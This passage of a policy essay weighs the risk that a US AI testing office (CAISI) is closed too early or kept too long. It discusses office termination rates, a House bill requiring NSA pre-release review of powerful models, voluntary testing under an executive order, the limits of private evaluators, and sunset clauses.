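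The first half of the argument is weak for a small office without a statute. At a termination rate of 5% a year, such an office would last 20 years on average, and CAISI would cost about $200 million over that period at its present $10 million a year. At Kaufman's rate of 0.3%, it would be expected to last about 300 years and cost $3 billion. $200 million is still a lot to pay for an unnecessary office, but it is hardly a permanent burden. A secretary could also close the office much sooner, and CAISI has no power to restrict anyone in the meantime.

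The argument is stronger for functions than for the bodies that perform them. Only 1% of federal programs were terminated each year, and when Congress broke up the homeland security office for countering weapons of mass destruction, it preserved the office's work. If Congress decided that the government should test AI models, the testing might well continue long after CAISI was gone.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler back a bill, introduced in November, that would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations.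 The June 2026 executive order, by contrast, sets up voluntary access for up to 30 days and rules out mandatory licensing.

A later president could revoke the order in a day, but removing the duty in the bill would take another law. The duty would also remain if CAISI closed, because a different agency would enforce it. Anyone worried about precautions that can't be reversed therefore has more reason to examine this bill than to oppose a testing office. If the government misses the deadline, the bill lets a developer release its model, which limits one kind of harm from neglect.

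However, organizations sometimes outlast their functions, and a new administration can often weaken a precaution without closing an office. The offices stayed open, but both AI institutes lost their work on bias, and the duty to buy screened DNA was in doubt for eighteen months.

The argument is about offices that have turned out to be unnecessary, but the studies give average rates, and none measured how quickly governments close those offices in particular. Governments close many bodies, but they don't seem especially good at choosing the ones they no longer need, since neither missed targets in Britain nor low program ratings in the United States seemed to lead to closure.

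A useful office runs much the same risk of termination as a useless one. If advanced AI proves dangerous, the estimated one-in-ten chance that CAISI will be gone within two years is concerning. Replacing it could take a long time. Even the small Administrative Conference of the United States took fifteen years to reopen, and a country can't wait that long during an outbreak. The option of creating an office later is also less useful if the people who could run it have taken other jobs.

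Private evaluators could fill some of the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both support outside testing, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that the companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them. Gottheimer argues that outside groups also lack the capacity and security clearances. He was promoting his own bill, but his point about clearances is hard to dispute when the tests concern weapons.

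A legislature can take both possible mistakes into account when it designs a precaution. It can make the body temporary, which greatly raised the chance of termination in Lewis's data. His example is the Resolution Trust Corporation, which had a limited job to finish after the savings and loan crisis. Some New Deal organizations outlived their end dates, but an end date still forces supporters to make the case again. End dates make the most sense for duties that restrict companies and laboratories, where an unnecessary rule does the most harm. An office that only tests and advises costs little to keep, and may need a statute more than an end date.
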